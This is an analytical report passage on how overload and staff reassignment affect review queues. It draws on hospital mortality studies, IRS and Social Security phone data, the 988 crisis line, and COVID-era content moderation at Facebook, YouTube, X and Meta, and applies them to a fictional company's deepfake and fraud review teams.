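Hospital porters' trips took about 3% less time when the workload was 20% higher, but porters who had been busier than usual for four hours slowed down again. In the surgery unit, where the average stay was 13 days, a 10% higher load shortened stays by about 20%. Each percentage point of extra load over the previous week then lengthened them by about 2%. The average load was 78%, so a unit running 10% busier is 7.8 points above normal. After a week at that level, the slowdown lengthens stays by about 16%, which cancels most of the gain.

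Doctors can send patients home early, so a shorter hospital stay doesn't prove that anyone worked faster. Kc and Terwiesch therefore included porters, who can't shorten a job by stopping halfway. They also found that surgery patients left earlier when the unit was busy. Each day of early discharge raised the odds of death in the next 30 days by about 14%, but so few patients died after discharge that this added less than one death per thousand patients.

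Sustained overwork had a larger effect. Among patients who arrived after a week in which load was ten points above normal, the death rate in hospital was about 2.2 percentage points higher; the average was 6.8%. The estimate is very uncertain, and the data fit anything from a 7% to a 90% increase in the odds of death. Kc and Terwiesch had no daily staffing records, and they chose the four-hour and seven-day windows because those fitted the data best. A safety team should expect a slowdown but shouldn't assume it will start on day seven.

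*Past the Point of Speeding Up* found a similar reversal in a larger group of hospitals. As occupancy rises, stays get longer, then shorter as staff speed up, then longer again once staff can't work any harder. The bank workers in the previous section also lost most of the time they had saved by hurrying, in their case within half a day.

The launch lasts ten days, so the company shouldn't count early speed as extra capacity. If deepfake reviewers go from 20 cases an hour to 23 on the second day, a manager might send three borrowed reviewers home just before the pace drops. The manager should also check whether reviewers are deciding cases faster or only reading less of each one, which would be like a hospital discharging patients too early.

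### The level at which deaths rise

A team near its limit may cope well until its workload passes a threshold, then suddenly do worse. Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013) looked for such a threshold in *Stress on the Ward*, using the records of 82,280 patients from 83 German hospitals in 2004 and 2005. All the patients had one of six dangerous conditions, such as a stroke or pneumonia. For each day of a patient's first week, the researchers estimated how the chance of dying that day varied with the highest occupancy the patient had experienced so far.

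Hospital occupancy had no detectable effect on deaths until it reached 92.5% (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 96.0%), but above that threshold the risk of death rose steeply. About 17% of patients experienced a day above the threshold, and Kuntz and colleagues attribute 78 of the 541 deaths among them (about one in seven) to high occupancy.

They explain the threshold by the order in which a hospital uses up its reserves. It first fills its spare beds. Then managers arrange overtime, borrow staff and cancel planned operations, while doctors and nurses work harder. Patients notice little until those options run out. After that, staff cut corners even with very ill patients, and stress leads to more mistakes.

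Early discharge could have produced a false threshold. If doctors send healthier patients home when a ward fills up, the patients who remain are sicker, and the death rate rises even if care is no worse. Kuntz and colleagues counted discharged patients as survivors, and they estimated the threshold at 92.4% when they modeled discharge decisions separately. They had no daily staffing records, so they can't tell whether deaths rose because wards were full or because too few nurses were on duty.

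The 92.5% threshold is not a target for reviewer utilisation, because Kuntz and colleagues had no reliable bed counts and measured occupancy against the busiest day each department had recorded. Smaller hospitals also reach their limit at much lower occupancy, according to a University of Basel study that Niggli describes in *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality*. Queueing theory would predict this, because random peaks in demand are larger relative to a small team. The fictional company's ten deepfake reviewers could therefore be overloaded while overall utilisation across all 60 reviewers still looks manageable.

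A threshold makes flexible staffing more valuable. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that 1% more capacity would cost €1.37 million per life saved with permanent staff, but €0.79 million if doctors and nurses came in only on the 4% of days above the threshold. The lower figure assumes that the extra staff are available, but in the New York trial of surge nurses described earlier, managers often couldn't find enough.

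According to the same model, sharing patients between hospitals less than 30 kilometres apart would have prevented about a third of the 78 deaths. Transferring patients from a hospital above the threshold to one well below it helps one group of patients without measurably hurting the other. Moving reviewers works the same way only if the queue they leave has spare capacity. During the launch, none of the older queues has nearly as much spare capacity as the deepfake queue needs.

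### What a long wait costs

Among 5.2 million patients admitted from emergency departments in England between April 2016 and March 2018, the risk of dying within 30 days started to rise after five hours in the department and kept rising until at least the twelfth hour. There was about one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours.

Those records don't show how ill each patient was on arrival. Analysts adjusted for age, other illnesses and crowding, but a patient who is hard to diagnose may both wait longer and be more likely to die. Studying one condition reduces that problem. *Rapid transfer to specialist orthopaedic ward reduces mortality in hip fracture patients* followed 6,170 patients and found 30-day mortality 44% higher among those who waited more than four hours for a ward. But the delayed patients had more illnesses and did worse on a memory test, and adjustment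 may not remove every such difference.

Howlett, Cameron and Wood (2026) estimate one extra death for every 69 medical patients who wait more than four hours for a bed after doctors decide to admit them. In their example, a hospital admits 12,000 medical patients a year and 56% of them wait that long, which implies about 97 extra deaths a year.

Howlett and colleagues also found that each hour of waiting for a bed was followed by 2.15 more hours on the ward. The average patient waited 6.2 hours and so stayed about 13 hours longer. With 33 admissions a day, the extra time fills about 18 beds, which makes later patients wait. They therefore argue that a hospital with a standing backlog of 20 patients could admit one extra patient a day for three weeks and then stay caught up.

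That remedy works only if waiting causes the longer stays. If sicker patients wait longer and stay longer, clearing the backlog will free fewer than 18 beds. A safety team can more easily check whether waiting makes fraud cases take longer to review. It can compare review times for similar cases that waited one day or five days only because of when they happened to arrive.

COVID-19 put whole hospitals under strain for months. CIDRAP's *COVID-19 surges at US hospitals may have led to 6,000 deaths* reports on a study of 144,116 patients at 558 hospitals between March and August 2020. The researchers scored each hospital by its number of COVID-19 patients, weighted by severity, relative to its beds. The risk of death was about twice as high at the hospitals with the highest scores. Nearly one in four deaths may have been due to the surge. The link between surges and deaths was stronger in summer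 than in spring, even though doctors had better treatments by then.

A later study covered 620 hospitals during the Delta wave, from July to November 2021. According to ACP Hospitalist's *One in five COVID-19 deaths during Delta wave* (2024), it attributed about 7,375 COVID-19 deaths, or one in five, to strain and found no difference between large hospitals with advanced equipment and small ones. The effect remained after more than a year of practice. These figures could be too high, because full hospitals may admit only the sickest people, which would raise their death rates even if care were equally good.

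### The patients hospitals put off

To treat COVID-19 patients, hospitals moved staff and beds away from other care. *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions* looked at patients with five other conditions in Ontario and Alberta. These patients' 30-day death rate and length of stay did not change significantly as COVID-19 cases rose. In the same hospitals, COVID-19 patients were more likely to die during surges, even though extra staff had been moved to their care. The other patients who got a bed seem to have been well protected.

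That finding covers only people who got a bed. *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (French, Hulse and colleagues, 2021) describes how American hospitals suspended many preventive and planned procedures, and how some people's serious conditions progressed as a result. Emergency department visits for heart attacks fell by 23% in spring 2020, though the number of heart attacks probably didn't fall that much.

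Three hospitals in Saudi Arabia and Bahrain had half as many emergency visits in June and July 2020 as a year earlier, according to *Prevalence, Causes, and Adverse Clinical Impact of Delayed Presentation of Non-COVID-19-Related Emergencies*. Of 256 patients with emergencies unrelated to COVID-19, 52% came late. Their heart rates and oxygen levels on arrival were similar to those of patients who came promptly, so the study is weak evidence of how much the delay hurt them. It also couldn't include people who never came to the hospital.

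Recovery can take years. England's waiting list for planned hospital treatment was about 4.6 million before the pandemic and fell below 4 million in spring 2020 because family doctors were referring fewer patients. It then climbed to nearly 7.8 million in September 2023 and was still above 7 million at the end of 2025. The pandemic was only part of the cause, since the list was already growing before 2020 and strikes later slowed treatment.

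The early fall in the list is a warning for a team that has taken reviewers off fraud. If victims get no answer, some will stop reporting, and the fraud queue will shrink while the fraud continues. The company could compare reports with a measure that doesn't depend on victims continuing to report to it, such as payment disputes from banks. If disputes stay level while reports fall by half, the shorter queue doesn't mean there is less fraud.

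### Why separate queues can beat a shared one

In simple queueing theory, one shared queue is always better than separate queues for people who do identical work, because nobody is idle while a case waits. With separate queues, one reviewer can run out of cases while a colleague has ten waiting.

An emergency department in northern California got faster after it stopped pooling patients. Until August 2008, patients there waited in a shared queue, and a doctor took responsibility for one only when a bed became free. The department then began assigning each patient to a doctor at triage, and each doctor managed a set of beds. Song, Tucker and Murrell (2013), in *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, analysed 231,081 visits from 2007 to 2010 and found that stays became 10% shorter. The published version compared the change with that in a control group and found that stays became 17% shorter and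 waits 9% shorter.

The theory failed because it assumes that people work at the same speed under either system. Song and colleagues argue that doctors with their own queues could see how many patients were waiting for them and shorten those waits by following up on a test result or discharging someone promptly. In a shared pool, a doctor who slows down near the end of a shift leaves the next patient to a colleague. Psychologists call this *social loafing*. Further analyses didn't support the idea that doctors with their own queues saved time by giving worse care.

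A small increase in speed can outweigh the advantage of sharing a queue. The table uses the standard formulas for two reviewers who each decide 20 cases an hour. The last column shows how much faster reviewers with separate queues would have to work to match the shared queue's turnaround. The required increase is ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is utilisation.

| Utilisation | Turnaround, separate queues | Turnaround, shared queue | Extra speed needed to match |
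|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | 25% |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 8 minutes | 16% |
| 90% | 30 minutes | 16 minutes | 9% |
| 99% | 5 hours | 2.5 hours | 1% |

Larger teams gain more from sharing a queue. With separate queues, ten reviewers at 90% utilisation would have to work about 50% faster to finish cases as quickly as they would with a shared one. The Californian department usually had between two and five doctors on duty, so it had less to lose from separate queues than a large team would. During an overload, the advantage of sharing disappears for a team of any size, because every reviewer always has another case to take. Only the reviewers' speed and the order in which they take cases matter then.

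The study covers one department, and the doctors got their own queues and control of their beds at the same time, so it can't show which change helped. A doctor also has many more ways to save time than a reviewer checking a three-minute deepfake. The result probably applies best to long investigations, where one person has to request records and follow up on them.

Separate queues would also leave an urgent case stuck if its reviewer fell ill. The company could avoid this by keeping urgent cases in a shared queue. It could still give each deepfake reviewer a visible batch of 20 non-urgent cases, about an hour's work, and return any unopened cases to the shared queue after two hours. This would preserve most of the reviewers' sense of ownership.

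### From patients to flagged cases

Hospital researchers could find these effects because staff can see patients, measure their condition and record what happens to them. A nurse can notice that a waiting patient has turned grey, but a flagged conversation looks the same after ten hours as after one unless the user writes something new. Software could rescore a waiting case whenever the account becomes active again, but someone who has logged off to carry out an attack won't send new messages that would raise the score.

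Hospitals and companies differ even more in follow-up. English analysts could count deaths up to 30 days after admission because the country registers every death. A company that closes an account rarely learns whether the fraudster opened another one, or whether a user who wrote about suicide is alive. It therefore can't calculate an equivalent to the hospital figure of one death per 82 patients, and it can't use that figure to determine how many hours a deepfake or a grooming case can safely wait.

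A company can still look for the point where its own decisions get worse. Kuntz and colleagues suggest that hospitals study common problems, such as medication errors and readmissions, because deaths are too rare to show a threshold in a single department. For reviewers, the equivalent is the share of decisions that a second reviewer would change. Suppose that share is 5% on ordinary days and 8% on very busy ones. The company would need to recheck about 1,050 decisions from each type of day to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For deepfakes, this would take about 105 hours, or roughly two days of the team's normal spare time. The second reviewers should recheck the decisions after the surge, so that their own fatigue doesn't affect the result, and without knowing which day each decision came from.

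Hospitals also have physical limits that a review queue lacks. When a ward is full, managers have to cancel operations or send patients elsewhere, but deepfakes can keep accumulating in a queue. The company therefore has to set its own limit in advance, for example by deciding to stop admitting new users when the backlog reaches 500 hours.

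## Evidence from call centres and benefit offices

Government offices are a closer match for a review queue than hospital wards are, because letters to a tax office can pile up for months before anyone outside notices, while everyone on a full ward can see the problem. Government staff often handle several kinds of work, each with its own training and queue, and the agency publishes targets for only some of those queues. A safety team is in the same position during a launch if executives and journalists ask about deepfakes every day and nobody asks about fraud.

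A call centre needs idle staff so that someone is free to answer quickly when a phone rings, but a flagged case stays in the queue until a reviewer opens it.

### Phones and letters at the tax agency

At the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the same representatives answer calls and process letters, including amended tax returns and claims from victims of identity theft. The agency's paper backlog exceeded 35 million items at one point during the pandemic. According to the National Taxpayer Advocate (2024), who heads an independent office inside the agency, the backlog drove tens of millions of frustrated people to phone. In the 2022 filing season, which runs from January to mid-April, representatives answered about 15% of callers waiting to speak to one.

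The Treasury Secretary then set a goal of 85% for 2023. The agency hired about 5,000 more phone staff and moved employees from other jobs to the phones each filing season, according to *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times* (2025) by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA). The table uses figures from *2026 Filing Season* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

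| Filing season | Goal for callers answered | Callers answered | Average wait (minutes) | Letters waiting at the end (millions) | Share of letters late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 35% | 15.5% | 28 | 7.3 | 55% |
| 2023 | 85% | 85.2% | 3 | 7.4 | 61% |
| 2024 | 85% | 87.6% | 3 | 6.8 | 66% |
| 2025 | 85% | 87.0% | 3 | 7.6 | 64% |
| 2026 | 70% | 72.6% | 8 | 6.8 | 59% |

A letter generally counts as late after 45 days. Before the pandemic, about 2 million letters were waiting at the end of a typical season. The backlog had passed 7 million before the 85% phone target existed, so the target didn't create it. But the agency then met the target for three years without making much progress on the letters. The target wasn't the only reason, since claims for one pandemic tax credit made up about 21% of the letters waiting in 2024.

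To answer 85% of callers at the busiest times, the IRS had to keep many representatives free at other times. GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026) found that representatives spent 58% of their time on phone service in the 2025 season and 42% on letters. They spent more than 950,000 hours, or 22% of their phone time, waiting for calls. They couldn't work on letters while they waited, because the IRS doesn't want a representative to have one taxpayer's file on the screen while talking to another. Their unit worked nearly 1.2 million hours of overtime in the same season.

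In 2023 the idle time was even higher, at nearly 1.3 million hours. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) calculates that staff closing 1.21 cases an hour could have used that time to settle more than 1.5 million cases. This is an upper limit, since any phone service needs some idle time.

Victims of identity theft have waited longest. In the 2026 fiscal year, the agency took an average of 600 days to close their cases, down from 676 two years earlier, and more than 500,000 people were still waiting. Staff in the specialist unit spent 15% of their hours on the phones during the 2026 season, but this accounts for little of the delay. A queue of 500,000 with a 600-day wait implies, by Little's law, that the unit closes roughly 830 cases a day. If staff spent one season's phone hours on cases instead, they would close about 16,000 more, or 3% of the queue. The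 Advocate says the main cause is unclear and could be too few staff or an inefficient process.

### People who write or call again

Agency officials told GAO that they had set "critical levels" for two categories of letter, 900,000 for individuals and 600,000 for businesses. Above those levels, they expect people to call or write again, which adds to the work of the same representatives. These levels are a real-world version of the critical backlog in the earlier arithmetic on duplicate reports.

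Business letters passed their critical level in September 2025, at 609,000. The Advocate counted 875,000 in what appears to be the same category in April 2026. The agency had critical levels for only two categories, which made up about 10% of all waiting letters at the end of the 2025 season. It had none for the rest, including letters about identity theft.

Total calls to the main lines fell from about 64 million in the 2022 season to 26 million in 2023, when staff began answering most callers who wanted to speak to them. Fewer repeat calls could explain the drop, but so could fewer questions about pandemic payments, and the two effects can't be separated using the published figures.

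Repeat calls also make demand hard to measure. In the 2026 season, the line for people who owe tax and want to pay in instalments received 3.4 million calls, and representatives answered 1.1 million. Those calls could have come from 1.1 million people who each called about three times before getting through, or from 3.4 million people who each called once, 2.3 million of whom never spoke to anyone. A planner who staffs the line for 3.4 million conversations could be hiring about three times as many representatives as it needs. A safety team faces the same uncertainty with deepfake reports unless its software links reports about the same video.

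### After the agency lowered its target

For 2026, the agency cut its phone goal to 70% so that representatives could spend more time on letters, as the Advocate had recommended. Idle time fell from more than a million hours in 2025, by the Advocate's count, to about 333,000. The number of letters waiting fell by 800,000, even though 600,000 more arrived than in the previous season and the unit had 16% fewer staff.

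At 1.21 cases an hour, the idle hours saved, at least 667,000, would be enough to settle about 800,000 cases. The close match is partly luck, because staffing, overtime and the mix of letters also changed. Calls to the main lines also fell by 11%, which officials attributed to better online tools and possibly to the smaller backlog of letters.

The change made phone service worse. A larger share of callers never got through, and if each of the 6.9 million people who reached a representative waited five minutes longer, they spent about 575,000 more hours on hold, nearly an hour for every hour of staff time saved. The Advocate, who supported the change, calls the choice "the lesser of two evils". Whether it was worthwhile depends on how much harm a late letter does, which the agency doesn't measure.

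The wider backlog of all work that needed a person, including tax returns, still grew from 9 million items to 10.5 million. The agency had sent far more paper returns to outside companies for scanning, and those companies can't make the small corrections that its own staff make while typing a return in, so errors surfaced later. Suspended or redirected returns rose from 3.4 million to 5.4 million, though suspected identity theft and other problems also contributed. A safety team that lets software settle more cases should check whether errors surface later in appeals.

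The agency also tried to borrow staff, and its experience supports the earlier warning about training time. By April 2026, it had assigned 977 people from other divisions, including 337 from IT, to help with letters for 120 days. Full training takes about 16 weeks, almost as long as the assignments themselves. None of the 977 worked on a letter during the filing season, and officials expected to extend most of the assignments into October. Of 2,239 new hires, only 524 were fully trained in both phones and letters when the peak began in mid-February.

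### What the answer rate left out

For the 2024 filing season, the IRS reported that it answered 88% of callers after an average wait of three minutes. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that these figures covered 33 phone lines and left out 27 others, which handled about a third of the calls that staff answered. Average waits on the other lines were 17 to 19 minutes. With all 60 lines included, the answer rate was 63%.

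The rate also depended on which months were counted. On the 33 lines, it was 92% in January 2024 and 48% in June, after the filing season had ended and managers had moved staff back to answering letters. The rate also counts only callers placed in a queue for a representative. Representatives answered 32.1% of all calls received during the 2024 season and 24.4% over the rest of the fiscal year, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate (2024). Some of the other callers got what they needed from a recording, so the true success rate lies between the share of all calls answered by representatives and the reported rate.

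TIGTA recommended that the agency publish answer rates and wait times for all staffed lines throughout the year. The agency refused, arguing that the answer rate doesn't show what callers experience and that publishing more wait times would confuse the public. It also said it could not change the official measure by itself, because the Treasury and the White House budget office set it.

Lowering the target did not fix poor service on the phone lines it excluded. In 2026, lines outside the main group received 43% of all calls. Staff answered 34% of those, after an average wait of 27 minutes. Representatives answered 19% of the 2.4 million calls to the line that people must often use to release a refund frozen over suspected identity theft.

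### Field-office staff on Social Security's phones

In July 2025, the Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions and disability benefits, temporarily assigned about 1,000 field-office employees to its overloaded national phone line. These employees normally help people in person with claims and problems. In the five months before the move, the line received more than 8.6 million calls a month and callers waited 93 minutes on average, according to The Independent's *Social Security is pulling workers from its field offices*, which cites data obtained by the Washington Post.

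The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP, 2026), a left-leaning research institute, reports that this increased the number of phone agents by 25% and that the agency later moved in more staff from elsewhere. It says the agency had some success in shortening hold times. But the agency also introduced a new phone platform with callbacks and automated answers, so the extra staff may explain only part of the improvement.

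Accounts of the effect on field offices conflict. The agency said it was moving a small percentage of field staff and could speed up the phone line without disrupting local services, according to Briefly's *Efforts to shrink Social Security's phone wait times are putting a strain elsewhere*, a digest of a public radio report. Workers at offices around the country told the reporters that the moves were disruptive and made people wait longer for other services, according to WBHM's *Efforts to shrink Social Security’s phone wait times are putting a strain elsewhere*. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025), senators complained that the reassigned employees had only a few days' notice.

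The agency put the number of people moved at 1,000, but AFGE Council 220, the field-office workers' union, counted more than 2,000 and expected offices to lose 8.4% of their staff to the phone line. The union's figures imply about 24,000 field employees, so 1,000 would be about 4% of them.

Losing 4% of its staff can seriously affect an office that is already busy. If an office runs at 95% utilisation, losing 4.2% of its staff raises utilisation to 99% and cuts spare time by more than four fifths. Losing 8.4% raises it to nearly 104%, and the queue then grows every day. Managers at headquarters would see a large gain on the phones in exchange for a small percentage of field staff, because the phone team is much smaller than the field workforce.

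In May 2025, two months before the move, most retirees and survivors already waited more than 28 days for an appointment. According to CBPP, that was the last month for which the agency published detailed customer service figures. The complaints from field offices are plausible, but there is no public measurement of how many claims the move delayed or for how long.

### A launch with money behind it

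The United States launched 988, a three-digit number for its suicide and crisis line, on 16 July 2022. Planners knew the date and expected more calls, which makes it the closest of these cases to a product launch. Local centres answer first, and backup centres elsewhere take any calls the local ones can't.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Implementation of the 988 Number Brought More Calls and Texts* (2022) that callers waited less in the first weeks of the 988 number, even though more people made contact. In August 2022, the line received 45% more calls, texts and chats than a year earlier. The share answered rose from 67% to 88%, and the average wait fell from 2 minutes 30 seconds to 42 seconds.

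Most of the improvement was in written contacts rather than phone calls. The table compares December 2021 with December 2022, using federal data reported in Good Morning America's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline expands capacity, access in 6 months since launch*.

| | December 2021 | December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 260,095 | 371,655 |
| Calls answered | 81% | 87% |
| Chats answered | 24% | 96% |
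| Texts answered | 52% | 99% |
| All contacts answered | 64% | 91% |
| Average wait | 172 seconds | 44 seconds |

Multiplying contacts by the share answered gives about 166,000 answered contacts in the first month and 338,000 in the second, so the number answered roughly doubled while demand grew by 43%. The old line had left three quarters of its chats unanswered, so planners had an obvious place to add people. These are before-and-after figures, and a quick answer doesn't prove that the caller got good help, but they show that a launch doesn't have to lengthen queues if capacity grows first.

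That capacity was expensive. The federal government has given states more than $1 billion for the line since 2020 and expected them to find their own long-term funding, according to Axios' *California's suicide hotline answer rate lags behind U.S. average* (2024). States did so unevenly. In May 2024, answer rates ranged from 66% in Illinois to 97% in Montana. Kansas set aside $10 million a year, and its centres answered in about 20 seconds in the first half of 2023, compared with 32 seconds nationally (Kansas Health Institute, 2023). One well-funded state isn't enough to prove that money made the difference, but queueing theory would predict this pattern.

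The backup centres made low in-state answer rates harder to notice. A year after 988 launched, the national answer rate was 93%, but centres in Alabama answered only 55% of the calls from their own state, according to Partnership to End Addiction's *988 Crisis Lifeline Has Received Almost 5 Million Contacts in First Year*. Overflow routing helps callers reach someone, though perhaps not someone who knows the local services, but it also lets a centre remain short-staffed. A company that sends overflow cases to an outside vendor should therefore track the share it sends from each harm area as well as the overall turnaround.

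Demand kept growing after the launch, and monthly contacts passed half a million in May 2024, up about a third in a year. KFF's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, a review of the first two years, found that some early gains had shrunk.

### Changing the plan during the day

Commercial call centres adjust staffing much faster than these agencies do. *Telephone Call Centers* (Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, 2003) describes how planners usually forecast the calls for each short interval of the day, often half an hour, calculate how many agents each interval needs, and then build shifts to provide them. The forecast has to allow for callers who hang up and try again, or it will count one person's problem several times.

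Call centres usually fix shifts days or weeks ahead, but managers can learn a lot about the rest of a day from its first hours. Mehrotra, Ozluk and Saltzman (2010), in *Intelligent Procedures for Intra-Day Updating of Call Center Agent Schedules*, developed a method that uses this information. The manager updates the forecast from the calls received so far, recalculates the staff needed, and chooses schedule changes that balance labour costs against service quality. They demonstrated the method with data from a real call centre.

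The fictional company could do the same on the first morning of a launch. On a normal day, it receives 250 of its 1,000 deepfake cases by ten o'clock. Suppose 500 have arrived by then, which is 100% above normal. Judging by past surprises, the company expects the rest of the day to run about half as far above normal, so it raises its forecast for those hours by 50%, from 750 cases to 1,125. Those 375 extra cases and the 250 already in the queue add 625 cases to the plan, or 31 hours of work. If each reviewer has four and a half productive hours left, the company needs seven more people on deepfakes.

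Few reviewers are worth moving for just an afternoon. By the earlier estimates, moving a fraud reviewer who has worked on deepfakes in the past few weeks breaks even within about two hours under the cμ rule. Moving one who is out of practice takes between three and 21 hours to break even. The company should therefore decide before the launch which seven people it would move. If it doesn't have seven suitable reviewers, it should use overtime or leave some deepfakes until the next day.

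A review team can also avoid most of the tax agency's idle time. Reviewers kept ready for imminent threats can work on deepfakes while they wait, because finishing a three-minute case delays the threat by about three minutes at most. This works only if the same people are allowed to see both kinds of material and can open both on one system. If privacy rules require separate rooms or accounts, these reviewers will sit idle between threats, as the agency's representatives did between calls.

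### Why the damage shows up late

Managers who move staff to meet a public target see the benefit almost at once, but the harm to the other queue takes time to appear. At the tax agency, an extra person on the phones shortened waits within the same hour, but a letter set aside in February did not count as late until April. At Social Security, the phone wait made national news, while longer waits for appointments were spread over many local offices.

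Suppose the fictional company promises to decide every deepfake case within a day, and a smaller launch brings 3,000 cases a day instead of 6,000. The deepfake team is short 50 hours of review time each day and takes all 50 from the fraud team, which reviews its oldest cases first. For simplicity, the example assumes everyone works at full speed.

| Day of the launch | Deepfakes decided within a day | Age of the fraud cases being decided | Fraud cases waiting |
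|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1 day | 1,200 |
| 6 | 100% | 3 days | 3,600 |
| 10 | 100% | 5 days | 6,000 |

On the second day, moving the reviewers appears to do almost no harm. By the tenth, fraud reviewers are deciding cases that arrived five days earlier, and at the example's expiry rate, a decision can still stop harm in only about 9% of them. Victims' complaints may take weeks longer to arrive, and by then the company may have reported a successful launch.

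A new metric won't necessarily fix this. In 2026, the tax agency replaced its answer rate with a similar one that also counts live chats, and the Advocate warned that it could bring back the old distortions if managers use it to add phone staff without checking unresolved letters. The company should give every queue a limit before the launch, such as 1,200 waiting fraud cases, and require a senior manager to approve any reassignment that would push a queue past its limit. In the example, that decision would come on the second day, when only one day's worth of fraud cases is waiting.

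## Evidence from social media and AI companies short of reviewers

In spring 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic led Facebook and YouTube to keep their reviewers at home and rely more on software, while people kept posting. Both companies then published figures on what they removed, which makes this the closest thing to a natural experiment on a shortage of reviewers. A launch causes a shortage differently, by multiplying cases while the number of reviewers stays the same.

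### The queues Facebook put first

Facebook relied heavily on contractors and did not want them to handle its most sensitive cases from home. It moved work on suicide and child exploitation to full-time employees, according to Axios' *Facebook gears up for long-term remote work* (2020). Fortune (2020) reported that terrorism cases moved too, and that "less extreme" categories were expected to get less attention. On a press call in May 2020, Facebook (2020) said its reduced workforce was prioritizing child safety, suicide and self-injury, terrorism, and harmful misinformation about COVID-19.

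The table shows how many pieces of content Facebook acted on in five areas. The figures come from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* and from *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* by Rosen (2020), Facebook's vice president of integrity.

| Harm area | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
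| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1 million | 479,000 | 1 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

On Instagram, which Facebook owned, actions fell the most in two of the areas at the top of the priority list. Actions on suicide and self-injury dropped by 79%, and actions on child exploitation by about half. Actions on hate speech, which was not on the list, more than doubled. The results differed because some areas depended more on people than others. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, explained that Facebook needed reviewers to judge suicide and child exploitation content and to help improve the software that finds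 copies of it. The company had just extended its automated detection of hate speech in several languages.

Giving a queue high priority does little to clear it if few people are allowed to work on it. The fictional company's 12 child sexual exploitation reviewers normally provide 72 hours of review time a day, and their queue requires 60. If only five of them could open that material from home, they would provide 30 hours, and half the work would wait even if the queue ranked first. Companies should decide before an emergency who else may see restricted material, and where.

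The shortage of reviewers doesn't fully explain Facebook's drop in actions on suicide and self-injury content. The count had already fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, though reviewers didn't go home until March. The count then fell to 911,000. Instagram's count was still 1.3 million in the first quarter, so its later drop is better evidence of the shortage's effect.

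Instagram's enforcement numbers recovered over the summer, while Facebook was still short of reviewers. By August, many reviewers were working again, though from home, and the company had improved its detection software. Some of the summer's actions may also have been on posts that had waited since spring. It isn't possible to tell from the published totals how much each of these contributed to the recovery.

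Rosen said that within each area, Facebook had dealt with the most harmful content first. If so, the extra harm was smaller than the drop in actions suggests. But the totals count mild and severe posts equally, so outsiders can't check his claim. There is also no good measure of what people saw. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) estimated that less than 0.05% of views were of suicide and self-injury content. That share could have doubled from 0.02% to 0.04% and still fit the estimate. For violent content and adult nudity, Facebook could not produce an estimate that quarter because it had prioritized removing harmful content over measuring it.

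### What the software got wrong

YouTube accepted more wrongful removals so that it would miss fewer harmful videos. It chose "to cast a wider net", as MyJoyOnline reported, and set stricter automatic rules for child safety and violent extremism, which tripled removals in those areas. YouTube removed more videos in the second quarter of 2020, the first full quarter under this arrangement, than in any earlier quarter, according to its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*.

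Appeals rose from 165,941 to 325,439, and the share that YouTube granted rose from about 25% to 50%. If those shares apply to all the appeals, the number of reinstated videos rose from about 41,000 to about 163,000. People who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, so the 50% rate doesn't show that half of all removals were wrong.

Facebook mostly stopped reviewing appeals. Users could register their disagreement, but the company warned that "we likely won't review content a second time". It still restored 533,000 posts removed under its terrorism rules and 135,000 removed under its rules on organised hate, apparently without processing any appeals in either area. That was about 6% and 3% of the posts it acted on in those areas that quarter, though some of the original removals may have been earlier. These figures include only the mistakes Facebook found itself.

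Facebook would look far more accurate than YouTube that spring if judged only by successful appeals. But YouTube's appeals gave it more information about its errors, and handling them took reviewers' time. At ten minutes each, the extra 159,000 appeals would take about 26,600 hours, or roughly three months' work for 68 reviewers at six productive hours a day. A company that plans to let software decide more cases during a surge needs to reserve reviewers for appeals, or it will not find out how many of the decisions were wrong.

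### Staff cuts at X and Meta

The shortage at X, formerly Twitter, came from deliberate staff cuts after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, reported in January 2024 that X's trust and safety staff had shrunk by about 30% worldwide. X took 20% longer than before to respond to reports of hateful posts, and 75% longer for hateful private messages.

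A busy team that lost 30% of its reviewers should slow down much more than X did. In the simple model with one reviewer and one queue, turnaround would take seven times as long if utilisation had been 65% before the cut, and at 70% or more the queue would never stop growing. X probably lost fewer reviewers than the total suggests, because the steepest cuts, of about 80%, were among its safety engineers. It may also have let software settle more reports. We can't tell from the figures how much of the delay came from the cuts, but an average across both kinds of report would have hidden the worse slowdown.

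Meta, Facebook's parent company, is replacing reviewers with AI. In March 2026, it announced that it would use more advanced AI systems wherever they consistently did better than its current methods, and would rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). People would still handle the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. By June, AI did half of the company's content review, and Meta wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

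In early tests, Meta reported that AI found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Meta gave no such comparison for suicide, self-injury or child exploitation, the areas where it had relied most on human reviewers in 2020.

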